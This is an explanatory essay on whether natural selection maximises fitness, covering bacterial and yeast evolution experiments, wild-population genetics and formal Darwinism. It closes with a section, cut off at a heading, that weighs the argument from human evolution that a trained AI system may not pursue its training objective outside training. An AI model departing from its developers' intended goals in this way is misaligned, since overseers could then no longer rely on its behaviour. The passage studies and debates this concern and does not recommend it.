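In this experiment, mean fitness relative to the ancestor comes close to meeting all three requirements for an optimisation target. The standard of comparison is fixed, mean fitness tends to rise, and a curve fitted to the early data predicted the later rise.

The experiment's design makes this possible. The experimenters keep the medium and temperature constant, so external changes do not alter which type is fittest. The bacteria are asexual, so recombination does not break up good combinations of genes. Glucose is scarce enough that cells stay sparse and release few waste products, which limits how much they change one another's environment.

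Mean absolute fitness still has not risen. Each culture multiplies about 100-fold a day and the researchers discard 99% of it, so an average cell leaves about one descendant per day, as it did in 1988. According to *The stagnation paradox*, a relative fitness above 1 also does not mean that evolved bacteria grow faster than the ancestor when the two are in separate flasks. Evolved populations grown alone produce fewer but larger cells than the ancestor.

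Scarce glucose has not removed frequency dependence completely. In one of the nine populations, selection kept different lineages coexisting for a time. Lenski and colleagues argue that such interactions cannot explain the long rise, because they favour mutations that help against current neighbours but need not help against a distant ancestor. A steady gain against the ancestor therefore suggests that the bacteria are getting better at coping with the constant parts of their environment. By the same argument, these competitions can miss some of what selection does, because a mutant that lives on its neighbours' waste could spread without raising the population's measured fitness against the ancestor.

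The evidence that mean fitness kept rising to generation 60,000 comes from nine of the 12 populations. One of the other three evolved the most striking new ability, eating citrate, a chemical in the medium that the ancestor cannot use. Lenski and colleagues left it out because its success depends so strongly on density and frequency that the usual competition would not be a suitable test. They left out the other two because those bacteria no longer form colonies that can be counted reliably.

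The nine populations have not converged on one level of fitness. At generation 60,000, their mean fitnesses had a standard deviation of about 5%. The three fittest had evolved mutation rates roughly 100 times the original rate. The least fit, Ara+1, also improved least after generation 40,000, although a less fit population should have more room to improve. Lenski and colleagues suspect that its earlier mutations led to genotypes for which few further mutations are beneficial.

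### Yeast that lose to their own ancestors

The bacteria's fitness can be measured against their original ancestor because a type that beats its predecessor also does better against that ancestor. But in 1983 Charlotte Paquin and Julian Adams reported yeast populations in which each new type had displaced the one before it, yet some later types lost to much earlier ones. They concluded that adaptive mutations can interact in ways that reduce a population's mean fitness.

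Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, found a clearer case and traced its cause. After one of their populations had evolved for 1,000 generations, a strain grown from one of its cells lost to the ancestor in competition. They compared this Late strain with the ancestor, which they called Early, and with an Intermediate strain from generation 335.

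| Competition | Advantage of the later strain |
|---|---|
| Intermediate against Early | +3.8% |
| Late against Intermediate | +1.2% |
| Late against Early | Often negative, depending on starting frequencies |
| Late against Early with its virus removed | +4.3% |

Late would beat Early by about 5% if the advantages simply added up, but it doesn't, because Early kills Late cells with a toxin. The toxin comes from a virus that lives inside yeast cells and passes from mother to daughter. In Early, the virus produces the toxin and makes its host immune to it. In Intermediate, the virus still confers immunity but no longer produces the toxin. Late cells neither produce the toxin nor resist it.

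Buskirk and colleagues confirmed this by removing the virus from Early, after which Late won at every starting frequency. They also put Intermediate's virus into virus-free Early cells, which did not significantly change the cells' fitness. Intermediate's 3.8% advantage must therefore come from mutations in the yeast's own genes.

To find out why the virus stopped making the toxin if its host gained nothing, Buskirk and colleagues mated yeast strains so that ancestral and mutant viruses shared the same cells. They repeatedly restarted each culture from a single cell to minimise competition between yeast cells. All the cultures lost the ability to kill, which suggests that the mutant viruses outcompete the ancestral ones inside a cell. The team thinks competition between viruses also explains the later loss of immunity, which no longer mattered once the surrounding yeast had stopped making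 toxin.

As with the three bacterial strains described earlier, no single score per strain can describe these results. But the yeast strains cannot keep replacing one another in a cycle, because neither can invade the other when rare. A few Early cells in a population of Late cells would make too little toxin to take over.

Even when fitness is measured against a frozen ancestor, the result depends on whether the ancestor still has its virus. Measured against Early as it was frozen, fitness rises to 1.038 and can then fall below 1. Measured against virus-free Early, the final strain has a fitness of 1.043. Both references are fixed and have the same yeast genes. The first comparison shows whether Late could compete in the original population, and the second shows how much Late's genes have improved its growth where there is no toxin.

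In *Failure to progress*, a commentary on the experiment, Greig and Ono (2021) conclude that natural selection can sometimes reduce fitness. This is true when fitness is measured relative to Early, but selection never directly favoured Late over Early. Late's lineage spread among yeast that had stopped making toxin, and it was fitter than those yeast.

Buskirk and colleagues think that Paquin and Adams mistook relatives from several coexisting lineages for ancestors and descendants. Paquin and Adams reported four complete replacements in 245 generations in one set of yeast and six in 305 generations in another. But even the strongest known mutations under those conditions, with an advantage of about 30%, would need at least 150 generations to take over a population of that size. The same objection may apply to *Physiological Characterization of Adaptive Clones in Evolving Populations of the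 Yeast* (Adams, Paquin and colleagues, 1985), which describes seven successive adaptive changes in just over 260 generations, or about 37 generations per change.

It is unclear how often yeast evolve to lose to their own ancestors. Of 142 populations that Buskirk and colleagues tested, about half had lost some or all of their killing ability by generation 1,000, and about 10% had lost both killing ability and immunity. Strains from that 10% would be vulnerable to the ancestor's toxin, but the team demonstrated the full sequence leading to a loss against the ancestor in only one population.

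### Genetic variance in fitness in wild animals

Field biologists have no frozen ancestor for comparison, but they can use the Fundamental Theorem to estimate how much selection should be adding to mean fitness. The estimate requires V_A(w), the additive genetic variance in relative fitness, which is fitness divided by the population mean. A V_A(w) of 0.1 means selection alone would raise mean absolute fitness by 10% in one generation.

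Bonnet, Morrissey and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic variance in fitness indicates rapid contemporary adaptive evolution in wild animals*, estimated this variance in 19 populations of 15 species (six birds and nine mammals). Field workers had followed the populations for 11 to 63 years and recorded 249,430 individuals. The study measured fitness as the number of offspring an animal produced in its lifetime, whether or not those offspring survived. Animals that died young counted as having none.

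Bonnet and colleagues used family trees to separate the effects of genes on fitness from those of mothers, birth years and other influences. Many earlier studies modelled fitness as a bell curve, which fits wild animals poorly because most leave few or no offspring and a few leave very many. Bonnet's team used a model that accounts for this skew and for the large number of animals with no offspring.

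The estimates ranged from 0.003 to 0.497. The median was 0.10 and the average was 0.185 (95% interval 0.088 to 0.303), about twice the average of earlier estimates. The intervals for ten populations excluded values below 0.001, so only about half of the populations showed clear evidence that selection was raising fitness. On average, heritable differences accounted for only about 3% of the variance in fitness. The rest included a great deal of luck, but the total variance was so large that 3% of it can still produce rapid change.

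Studies of single species show how uncertain such estimates can be. Moiron, Charmantier and Bouwhuis (2022), in *The quantitative genetics of fitness in a wild seabird*, analysed 28 years of records on about 6,000 common terns. Their estimates of additive genetic variance in lifetime fitness were effectively zero but highly uncertain. Simulations showed they had enough data to detect a modest variance in one component of lifetime fitness but not in the other. McFarlane, Gorrell and colleagues (2014), in *Very low levels of direct additive genetic variance in fitness*, reported very little variance in a population of North American red squirrels.

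High values of V_A(w) also seem hard to reconcile with the many wild populations whose traits hardly change. By the Secondary Theorem, selection changes a trait by the covariance between its breeding values and those for fitness, and a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. For a trait with a heritability of 0.3 and a V_A(w) of 0.185, the limit is √0.3 × √0.185, or 0.24 standard deviations of the trait per generation. Only about 5% of recorded rates of change in natural populations exceed 0.13. But a trait reaches the limit only if its breeding values are perfectly correlated with those for fitness. If selection acts on many traits at once, each may change too little to detect, and the conditions in which organisms grow can hide a genetic change.

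### Why the populations did not grow

If mean fitness rose by 10% per generation, a population that began by exactly replacing itself would be 73 times as large after ten generations. Bonnet and colleagues found no such growth in any of their 19 populations. They conclude that mutation, immigration or environmental change must have offset the gains from selection.

This conclusion relies on subtraction. If selection adds 10% and mean fitness stays the same, everything else must remove about 10%, but nobody measured that loss separately. Any error in V_A(w) therefore produces an equal error in the loss. If the true variance in one population is 0.02 instead of 0.10, the inferred loss falls from about 10% to about 2%.

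The subtraction also doesn't show the cause. A worsening climate, better parasites and crowding would each reduce mean fitness. So can competition among the animals themselves, even if their numbers stay constant, as in the earlier example of birds that win larger territories through aggression. Fisher would count all of these as environmental deterioration, although a conservation biologist would respond very differently to a warming climate than to tougher rivals.

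Bonnet and colleagues suggest that without adaptive evolution, the populations they studied would presumably have grown more slowly in recent generations, often much more slowly. This is plausible if fitness was lost to outside causes, such as a worsening climate. But if it was lost to competition within the population, slower growth does not follow, because less competitive animals would also have faced less competitive rivals. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need to raise members of different generations in the same conditions.

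### Parents and offspring in the same field

This is possible with annual plants, whose seeds researchers can store and sow in a later year. Shaw, Geyer and colleagues (2026), in *Realization of ongoing evolutionary adaptation in the field*, did it with partridge pea, a North American legume. They collected seeds from two sites in Minnesota and one in Iowa, grew them in a greenhouse, crossed the plants and sowed their seeds near each population's home site. They measured fitness as seeds produced per seed planted. The next year, they sowed seeds from the field-grown plants alongside another batch from the original crosses.

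The second batch from the original crosses showed how the parents' generation would have done in the later year's conditions. Shaw and colleagues could therefore divide the change from parents to offspring into selection, the difference between years, and a remainder. They estimated the part due to selection by weighting each family's first-year fitness by its seed production. The table gives mean fitness in all six comparisons.

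| Population and years | Parents, year 1 | Parents after selection, year 1 | Parents' generation, year 2 | Offspring, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa, 2015–16 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 3.64 | 1.19 |
| Iowa, 2016–17 | 3.64 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.41 |
| Grey Cloud Dunes, 2015–16 | 2.02 | 2.19 | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Grey Cloud Dunes, 2016–17 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 4.41 | 2.68 |
| McCarthy Lake, 2015–16 | 2.72 | 3.12 | 1.40 | 2.08 |
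| McCarthy Lake, 2016–17 | 1.40 | 1.75 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

Selection raised mean fitness by 8% to 25%, measured by the standard of the first year. The gain was statistically significant in every case except Iowa in 2015–16, although the paper's abstract reports adaptation in all six. The gains were generally well below the Fundamental Theorem's predictions from the estimated additive variance. Shaw and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the usual methods for dividing up variance assume a bell curve, which seed production does not follow.

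These gains cannot be negative, because weighting each family's fitness by its own seed production is mathematically the same as dividing the variance among families by their mean. Their positive sign is therefore not independent evidence for the theorem. The offspring provide a stricter test, because their fitness could have been lower than that of the parents' generation grown in the same year.

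Mean fitness was higher in the offspring than in the parents' generation in three of the six comparisons, covering both years at McCarthy Lake and one year at Grey Cloud Dunes. It was lower in the other three. In Iowa in 2016, the offspring produced about a third as many seeds per seed planted as the parents' generation. These differences may not be entirely genetic. The original crosses took place in a greenhouse, while the offspring came from seeds that formed in the field, where some plants fertilise themselves. Shaw and colleagues expect inbreeding to have been modest, but differences in seed quality could also have affected the comparison.

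Weather and other differences between years usually had a much larger effect on mean fitness than selection did. At Grey Cloud Dunes, seeds from the same crosses had a mean fitness of 0.92 in 2016 and 4.41 in 2017. At McCarthy Lake, mean fitness fell from 2.72 in 2015 to 1.40 in 2016 for the parents' generation, but only to 2.08 for the offspring. This is consistent with Shaw and colleagues' view that adaptation can reduce the effect of a bad year, even if mean fitness still falls.

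The families' ranking also changed from year to year, with many that did well in one year doing relatively poorly in the next, and some doing the reverse. Selection in the first year could therefore favour families that were about to become less fit, much as it favoured B just before A and B exchanged fitnesses. Shaw and colleagues cite a similar result for thale cress planted in two successive years, where genetic effects on fitness in one year predicted those in the other very poorly.

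Such direct tests are rare. Shaw and colleagues cite only two earlier studies that compared predicted with realised adaptation, and their own study covers one generation of selection at a time. They recommend following populations in the wild for several generations, which would show whether gains made under one year's selection add up after the fittest trait has changed several times.

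## What natural selection can be said to maximise

Biologists who study animal behaviour seldom measure a population's mean fitness. They usually assume that selection has shaped each animal to maximise its own fitness, and then work out how it should feed or how many eggs it should lay. *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (Birch, 2015) quotes three textbooks that rely on this assumption and notes that most population geneticists doubt anyone can justify it. Birch argues that even biologists who agree on a measure of fitness can mean four different things when they say selection maximises it.

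### Birch's four claims

Claims about what natural selection maximises differ in whether they concern a population's mean fitness or the fitness of individuals. They also differ in whether they concern where evolution stops or which way it moves. A phenotype is an organism's form or behaviour.

| Name | Concerns | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| MAX-A | Mean fitness, stopping point | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum |
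| MAX-B | Mean fitness, direction | Away from equilibrium, selection reliably pushes a population towards higher mean fitness, even if something else stops it from reaching a maximum |
| MAX-C | Individual fitness, stopping point | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the feasible phenotype that maximises its own fitness |
| MAX-D | Individual fitness, direction | Away from equilibrium, selection reliably pushes a population towards a point where every organism has that phenotype |

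The earlier prisoner's dilemma is a counterexample to MAX-A and MAX-B, because mean fitness halves as the population moves to a stable state where everyone defects. It is consistent with MAX-C, because a defector surrounded by defectors would only lose by cooperating. Game theorists call this stable state a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each individual's behaviour is the best response to what the others are doing.

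Sickle-cell anaemia shows the opposite pattern. People with one copy of the sickle-cell allele resist malaria, while people with two copies have the disease. Suppose people with one copy have a fitness of 1, people with none 0.9 and people with two 0.2. With random mating, the allele settles at a frequency of 11%, where mean fitness is 0.911, the highest that random mating allows. MAX-A therefore holds, but MAX-C fails because only about 20% of people have the fittest phenotype.

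One way to save MAX-C is to count only very durable equilibria as stable. In 1996 Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes temporary stops, which depend on genetic details, before it reaches a final one. A population at the sickle-cell equilibrium is at a temporary stop, because a mutation that gave malaria resistance without causing anaemia would set it moving again. Hammerstein argued that the final stop is a Nash equilibrium. Birch replies that theory alone cannot show that populations reach it, because the right mutations have to arise and the environment has to stay the same for long enough. For example, malaria could disappear before the resistance mutation arises, and the mutation would then give no advantage.

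Under the Fundamental Theorem, the partial change in mean fitness is never negative. Birch argues that this does not support MAX-B, because the partial change leaves out some of selection's effects, such as the loss of help when defectors spread. The philosopher Samir Okasha suggested in 2008 that the partial change is the effect of selection in a constant environment, where "environment" includes the frequencies of other genes. But if selection changes those frequencies by acting, they cannot stay constant while it acts. Birch concludes that Okasha's version applies only where genes do not interact and fitness does not depend on frequency, and biologists already knew that MAX-B holds there.

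### Inclusive fitness

When relatives interact, an individual's own number of offspring may be the wrong quantity to maximise. In *The purpose of adaptation*, Gardner (2017) explains that individuals with an allele for helping can have high fitness even if helping lowers their fitness, because their relatives often have the same allele and help them in return.

William Hamilton's inclusive fitness (1964) separates these effects. It equals an individual's personal fitness, minus every effect of its social partners' actions, plus the effects of its own actions on those partners. Each of these added effects is multiplied by relatedness, r, which measures the statistical association between two individuals' genes. Relatedness is 0 for random strangers and normally 0.5 for full siblings.

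In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator gives up 0.5 units of fitness to provide 2 units of help. Without help from others, a cooperator's fitness would be 1 and a defector's would be 1.5. A cooperator's inclusive fitness is therefore 1 + 2r, where r is relatedness, and a defector's is 1.5, so cooperation spreads if r is above 0.25. This is an instance of Hamilton's rule, under which selection favours helping if the benefit multiplied by relatedness exceeds the cost.

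The table follows each case from a population in which the winning type is very rare to one in which it has taken over.

| Relatedness | Cooperator's inclusive fitness | Defector's inclusive fitness | Winner | Mean inclusive fitness | Mean absolute fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | Defectors | Rises from 1 to 1.5 | Falls from 3 to 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | Cooperators | Rises from 1.5 to 2 | Rises from 1.5 to 3 |

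Mean inclusive fitness rises in both cases, even when mean absolute fitness halves. The two types' scores do not depend on how common each type is, and an experimenter could measure the cost, the benefit and relatedness beforehand. Mean inclusive fitness therefore meets all three requirements for an optimisation target in this game.

It does so because help benefits every recipient equally. With the payoffs that produced a stable mixture, by contrast, an unrelated individual loses 0.5 by cooperating with a cooperator but gains 0.5 by cooperating with a defector. Cooperating therefore changes from a gain to a loss on average once more than half of the population cooperates, so the standard shifts as the population evolves.

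Gardner derives a version of the Fundamental Theorem in which selection raises mean inclusive fitness by the genetic variance in inclusive fitness. Like the original, it covers only part of the total change in the mean. His earlier paper, *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, shows that the corresponding result for group fitness holds only when there is no selection within groups. The Portuguese man-of-war, a jellyfish-like colony of genetically identical animals, nearly meets this condition, but in most animal groups the members compete with each other.

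### Formal Darwinism

Grafen distinguishes the claim that selection improves fitness from the stronger claim that it leads organisms to act as if they were maximising fitness. He has been developing a mathematical basis for the stronger claim since 1999, in a project he calls formal Darwinism. The project connects the Price equation to an optimisation programme, which economists use to model rational choice. The programme has a set of possible phenotypes and a quantity to maximise, which here is an individual's expected fitness relative to the population mean.

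Grafen proves four links between the two. To illustrate them, suppose that animals can have fur 1, 2 or 3 cm long and that 3 cm is best.

- If every animal has 3 cm fur, there are no differences in fitness for selection to act on (no "scope for selection"), and no other length would spread if it appeared (no "potential for positive selection").
- If every animal has 2 cm fur, there is still no scope for selection, but there is potential, because 3 cm fur would spread.
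- If some animals have 1 cm fur and others have 2 cm, there is scope for selection, and the frequency of every allele changes by its covariance with relative fitness.
- If there is neither scope nor potential, every animal must have the best fur.

The proofs assume no mutation, that alleles enter eggs and sperm in fair proportions, and that all individuals face the same environmental challenges. The original version also assumes that an individual's fitness does not depend on what others do. In 2006 Grafen extended the links to social behaviour by using inclusive fitness as the quantity to maximise, but he still excluded frequency dependence.

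Birch accepts the proofs but denies that they establish MAX-C, even for a world without mutation. A population with neither scope nor potential for selection need not be at a stable equilibrium. If everyone carried one copy of the sickle-cell allele, they would all have the best phenotype. But after one round of random mating, a quarter of their children would have no copy and a quarter would have two, and mean fitness in the example would fall from 1 to 0.775. Conversely, a population with the allele at a frequency of 11% is at a stable equilibrium even though its members differ in fitness. Hammerstein's argument does not apply here, because it depends on mutation.

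Birch also finds no support for MAX-D. The links describe what happens at each step but don't show that successive steps bring the population closer to an optimum. In cycles like that of the three bacterial strains, each type displaces its immediate rival, but the population gets no closer to one. Inclusive fitness solves neither problem, so he concludes that formal Darwinism supports none of the four claims.

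Bourrat (2020), in *Adaptation, Local Frequency-Dependent and Global Frequency-Independent Selection*, reports two similar objections from Okasha's 2018 book. The first is that formal Darwinism does not apply when fitness depends on frequency. An optimisation programme needs a value for each phenotype, but the value of cooperating, for example, may depend on how many others cooperate. The second is that formal Darwinism does not adequately handle genetic constraints that make a population's fitness fall, as in the population of sickle-cell carriers.

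Andy Gardner and John Welch have proposed getting round the first objection by treating the population's current make-up as part of the environment. Every phenotype then has a definite value at a given moment, but the best phenotype in one generation may not be the best in the next. This preserves the idea that individuals behave as if maximising something, but the standard is no longer fixed.

Okasha and Paternotte, in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, describe themselves as "broadly sympathetic" to the project's aims. Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism*, is more doubtful, and finds it implausible that selection maximises anything closely related to fitness when fitness depends on a trait's frequency. This claim is too strong for the prisoner's dilemma, in which mean inclusive fitness rises throughout, but it seems right for the bacterial cycle.

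Grafen's formal darwinism project aims to show when we can treat an individual organism as though it had a goal. In *The formal darwinism project in outline*, he denies that fitness maximisation in his sense is a Lyapunov function, meaning a quantity that changes in only one direction as a system evolves, so the project does not promise an optimisation target that ranks whole populations.

### Averaging over many populations

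Grafen has said that if the links between selection and the appearance of design are too weak, Darwin was wrong. Bourrat shares this concern but approaches it differently, arguing that frequency dependence mostly affects local populations, whose members interact often. Biologists who call a trait an adaptation usually have a much larger set of populations in mind, sometimes spanning many species.

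Bourrat's main example is mimicry in butterflies. Predators avoid poisonous butterflies, so a harmless butterfly benefits from looking like one. As mimics become common, predators learn that many such butterflies are good to eat, and the benefit shrinks. Mean fitness in a local population may therefore not rise. But he argues that across many populations, individuals that can mimic a poisonous species do better than those that cannot, other things being equal.

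Bourrat imagines an infinite number of local populations that rarely exchange members. An allele's average effect on fitness across all of them covers every combination of neighbours it might have. He argues that this average stays nearly constant over short periods. The environmental part of the change in mean fitness then almost disappears, leaving the variance given by the Fundamental Theorem.

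Averaging fitness over several populations works if their changes cancel out, as they might if mimics were too common in some places and too rare in others. It fails if selection moves all the populations in the same direction. Suppose cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma make up 25% of one population and 75% of another, and crowding keeps the two equal in size. Before crowding takes effect, mean fitness over both is 2.25. After one generation, cooperators have fallen to 20% and 71%, and mean fitness is 2.19. Adding more populations of the same kind would not stop the decline.

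Bourrat acknowledges that biologists generally do not know an allele's average effect over so many populations, and so cannot use it to predict what a local population will do. He also accepts that Earth's limited energy keeps even global mean fitness, measured as a growth rate, near zero. He answers that organisms can still become better at turning energy into living matter, as they did when photosynthesis evolved. That may well be progress, but efficiency is a different quantity from mean fitness.

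### Fitness as apparent purpose

Gardner defends maximisation as a claim about purpose. In his view, Darwin's theory explains what adaptations are for, and organisms look as if their purpose were to maximise their fitness, or their inclusive fitness when relatives interact. He does not claim that mean fitness rises or that organisms are perfect. A poorly adapted animal can still show signs of its purpose, as a broken watch does.

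Gardner distinguishes weak adaptationism, the view that selection gives organisms an apparent purpose, from strong adaptationism, the view that they are optimal in every respect. Observation easily refutes the strong version, but he considers it a very productive research method. A biologist calculates what an optimal animal would do, compares this with what real animals do, and takes any large discrepancy as a sign that the model has left out something important.

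Gardner does not see a fall in mean fitness as an objection to the idea that individuals act to maximise their own fitness. That idea correctly predicts that selfishness will spread, whereas ranking populations by mean fitness predicts the opposite.

Biologists have good reason to study individuals instead of the population mean. Doing so lets them find the next step from current conditions, but gives them no fixed scale on which to add up many steps. They also risk explaining away failures, since they can keep revising a model until the animal looks optimal. Hihi, for example, may lay late simply because they cannot evolve to lay earlier. Researchers can still test a revised model against observations they did not use to revise it.

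Birch also thinks that some traits come close to maximising fitness. If selection maximises fitness only under special conditions, he argues, a near-optimal trait suggests that those conditions once held. Biologists could then look for separate evidence of how the organism's ancestors mated or inherited the trait. Birch prefers maximisation principles that hold only under particular conditions to a universal one.

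### "Long fur if cold, otherwise short"

Another way to keep the target constant is to include the changing conditions in its description. Suppose a species evolves long fur over thousands of generations in a cold climate, then evolves short fur after the climate warms. We could say that selection favoured long fur and later short fur, or that it favoured "long fur if cold, otherwise short" the whole time.

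The second description stays true when the climate changes. A biologist who knows how fur affects heat loss could write it down during the cold period and use it to predict correctly what would happen after the warming. We could add conditions for food, predators and rivals until the description covered every situation the species might face.

Some organisms follow conditional rules. Great tits, for example, adjust their laying date to the spring temperature. Selection could shape this response because the birds' ancestors lived through both warm and cool springs.

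But if the species with long fur had never experienced warmth, selection could not have favoured the "otherwise short" half of the rule. In the cold, an animal that always grew long fur, or one that would have gone bald in the heat, would have done just as well as one that could switch to short fur. The births and deaths of the cold period fit "long fur if cold, otherwise none" equally well, and we choose "otherwise short" only because we know, or later find out, what works in warm weather.

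Selection may remove the ability to switch. If maintaining it reduces fitness by 1%, animals with the ability would fall from half of the population to 1% in about 460 generations of constant cold. If maintaining it does not reduce fitness, mutations can still destroy it. At a rate of one such mutation per 100,000 gene copies in each generation, about 63% of copies would no longer work after 100,000 generations. It would be odd to say that selection favoured the conditional rule while the population was losing the ability to follow it.

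The rule "long fur if cold, otherwise short" describes a real effect of selection if the species regularly meets both climates. Suppose that fixed long fur gives a fitness of 1 in a cold generation and 0.8 in a warm one, while animals that can switch have a fitness of 0.99 in both. In a large population, selection favours the ability to switch if more than about 4.5% of generations are warm, and fixed long fur if fewer are. The outcome therefore depends on how often each climate occurs, which the rule leaves out.

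For the same reason, the rule does not rank populations. One population's fur might be slightly better for the cold and another's for the heat. To say which is better adapted overall, we have to decide how much each climate counts, and the right weights change if the climate does.

Once the rule is extended to cover every circumstance, it also becomes compatible with any possible change in the fittest trait, because it amounts to "have whatever trait leaves the most descendants in the circumstances". It would apply equally to a population adapting to a new climate and to bacteria going round in a cycle, so we cannot use it to judge whether either has improved.

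### The candidates compared

The table compares the main candidates by the first two requirements, with a separate row for each reference value of relative fitness. To meet the third requirement, biologists must also choose the measure and any weights in advance.

| Candidate | When does it increase? | Is its standard fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute fitness | Under selection on asexual types, or on one gene with random mating, if fitnesses are constant; it can fall in other cases | Only while each type's fitness stays the same |
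| Mean fitness relative to the population mean | Never, because it always equals 1 | No, the reference changes with the population |
| Mean fitness relative to the fittest type present | When the fittest type spreads; it drops when a fitter one appears | No, the reference changes with the fittest type |
| Mean fitness relative to a fixed ancestor | When types that displace their predecessors also do better against the ancestor | Yes, if the ancestor and the test conditions stay the same |
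| Geometric mean growth | The type with the highest value usually takes over a large asexual population, but the growth rate of a mixed population can fall on the way | Only if the mix of environments is stable over time |
| Invasion fitness | It is positive for a type that can invade, but returns to zero once that type is the resident | No, each resident sets a new standard |
| Mean inclusive fitness | When costs, benefits and relatedness are constant and the effects of helping simply add up; otherwise only the partial change is sure not to be negative | Only under those same conditions |
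| Cumulative fitness flux | On average, when selection keeps changing but the probabilities of the population's possible states do not | No, the same state can have different totals |

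## The comparison with training objectives in machine learning

None of the candidates in the table provides a fixed standard under all conditions. This is relevant to a well-known argument about artificial intelligence that starts from the claim that evolution optimised humans for one thing.

Developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve a score called the training objective. If the score measures error, they call it a loss and try to lower it. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, worry that a system could score well in training without adopting the objective as its own goal. Some see human evolution as a precedent.

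### The argument from evolution

Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, gives a version with two premises and a conclusion:

- Evolution optimised our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, which is the inclusive fitness of the previous section.
- Humans do not pursue inclusive genetic fitness, although they can now understand it.
- An AI system may therefore not pursue its training objective once it is capable enough to act in situations far from its training.

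Soares points out that apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and could not have reasoned about their genes. When humans became able to do so, they did not start eating for the sake of fitness, and they invented condoms. He likewise expects an AI system's abilities, but not its trained goals, to carry over to new situations. Apart from the comparison with evolution, he argues that a system can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately from many different tasks, whereas no equally strong pressure moves its goals towards those its developers prefer.

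Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the same comparison in *AGI Ruin* (2022). *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review from early 2025, quotes his claim that the ancestral environment optimised our ancestors "very strictly around this one thing and nothing else". The review describes evolution as a poor analogy for AI training, but its conclusion is still mostly pessimistic. Yudkowsky and Soares used the comparison again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and critics were still disputing it in 2026.

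### Is fitness the target or a measure?

In a comment on Soares's post, Kaj Sotala wrote that he did not understand what it would mean for evolution to optimise a species for fitness. He drew on Orr's review and objected, as discussed earlier, to measuring mean fitness against a fittest type that keeps changing. He also cited frequency dependence and differences between regions. He concluded that fitness is an abstraction that biologists define differently for different purposes, unlike the number of images a network classifies correctly.

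Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, develops this into an objection to the first premise. In his view, evolution selects for particular traits, such as pale wings or thick fur, and which ones it selects for keeps changing with circumstances. A trait's fitness measures how strongly selection favours it at the time.

Sotala gives the example of a breeder who likes pale moths. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of an allele for paleness, 48 have one and 16 have none. The breeder breeds from all of the first group, three-quarters of the second and half of the third. The frequency of the pale allele rises from 0.6 to 0.675, because each pale allele leaves about 1.38 times as many copies as each dark one. If the chosen moths mate at random and the breeder keeps the same rule, the share of moths that get to breed rises from 80% to 84%,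 so mean fitness has gone up. But the breeder was trying to get pale moths, not fit ones. Sotala notes that the equations would be the same if birds did the selecting, and thinks it would be as odd to say that natural selection was optimising for fitness as to say that the breeder was.

A critic who commented on the post accepts most of its facts about evolution but rejects this last step. The breeder chooses a colour first, and that choice determines fitness. In the wild, the surroundings determine which colour survives best. If the trees darkened, the breeder's moths would keep getting paler while the wild ones got darker. Survival and reproduction explain why selection on the wild moths reversed, which a list of the favoured colours would not. This is a good reason to say that natural selection favours reproductive success rather than a particular colour. It still doesn't give us a fixed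 scale, because the moths' fitnesses change when the trees darken.

### Do humans still pursue what selection favoured?

Sotala also disputes the second premise. He argues that people limited their families before contraception, since some foraging peoples have long practised infanticide. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, fieldworkers found that 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Infants also die if nobody looks after them, so a desire for sex alone could never have produced surviving children. Selection must also have favoured wanting children and caring for them, and most people still do both. In a 2022 survey, only 22% of people neither had children nor wanted them. He concludes that humans mostly still pursue the mixture of things that selection favoured, and that some people have always given more weight to parts of that mixture other than having children.

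The critic replies that this fits the argument, which is that humans' old drives persist but now lead to fewer children than they did in the conditions in which they evolved. The argument does not claim that humans have suddenly acquired new drives.

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares agrees that many people care a great deal about having children. But a fitness maximiser should stop loving its children if they could live on without genomes, and he doubts that human parents would. A commenter on that post adds that in the late 1980s the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rejected the idea that decision-making maximises fitness. On their account, animals and humans have adaptations for dealing with things such as food, mates and offspring, and these adaptations tended to raise fitness in the past.

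Both sides therefore accept the second premise, read literally, but disagree about how far behaviour has moved. In the discussion below his post, Sotala accepts the weak conclusion that an AI system that does what its developers want in one setting may not do so in another. The strong conclusion is that the system's behaviour will probably depart unrecognisably far from the objective. He thinks the human case doesn't support this, since most people still want children. The critic answers that the argument needs only the weak conclusion.

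### Winning at Go

The critic also concedes that fitness is "not a single stationary thing", but argues that this is equally true of some machine learning. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned them. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several systems learn at once and affect one another's rewards. The Go-playing program AlphaGo might at first win with a trick that fools weak opponents, but training stops rewarding the trick once its opponents learn to defend against it. The critic therefore thinks the argument does not depend on a fixed objective.

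Sotala answers that winning remains the goal throughout AlphaGo's training. Selection, by contrast, can favour bacteria that make a toxin and later favour those that don't. He compares this to rewarding AlphaGo for winning, then for losing, then for winning again.

This comparison equates a tactic with a goal. Making a toxin is one way of leaving descendants, just as the trick is one way of winning at Go. Bacteria that stop making the toxin become more common because they now leave more descendants, so the rule behind the reversal has not changed. The equivalent in Go is a trick that stops working, which the critic had already described.

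Sotala has a better point about what the learner acquires. He argues that every reward pushes AlphaGo towards one goal, a winning board, whereas evolution gave humans many separate motives, some only loosely connected to having children. The critic suspects that AlphaGo, too, relies on a collection of separate habits. Neither has direct evidence about how AlphaGo chooses its moves.

Another commenter argues that natural selection does optimise fitness, but only weakly and over a changing series of landscapes. Each step favours whatever does better at the time, even if relative fitness stays roughly constant. This agrees with Fisher's theorem, but the yeast that lost to their own ancestors show that such gains need not add up to a lasting improvement.

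### An objective that nobody has written down

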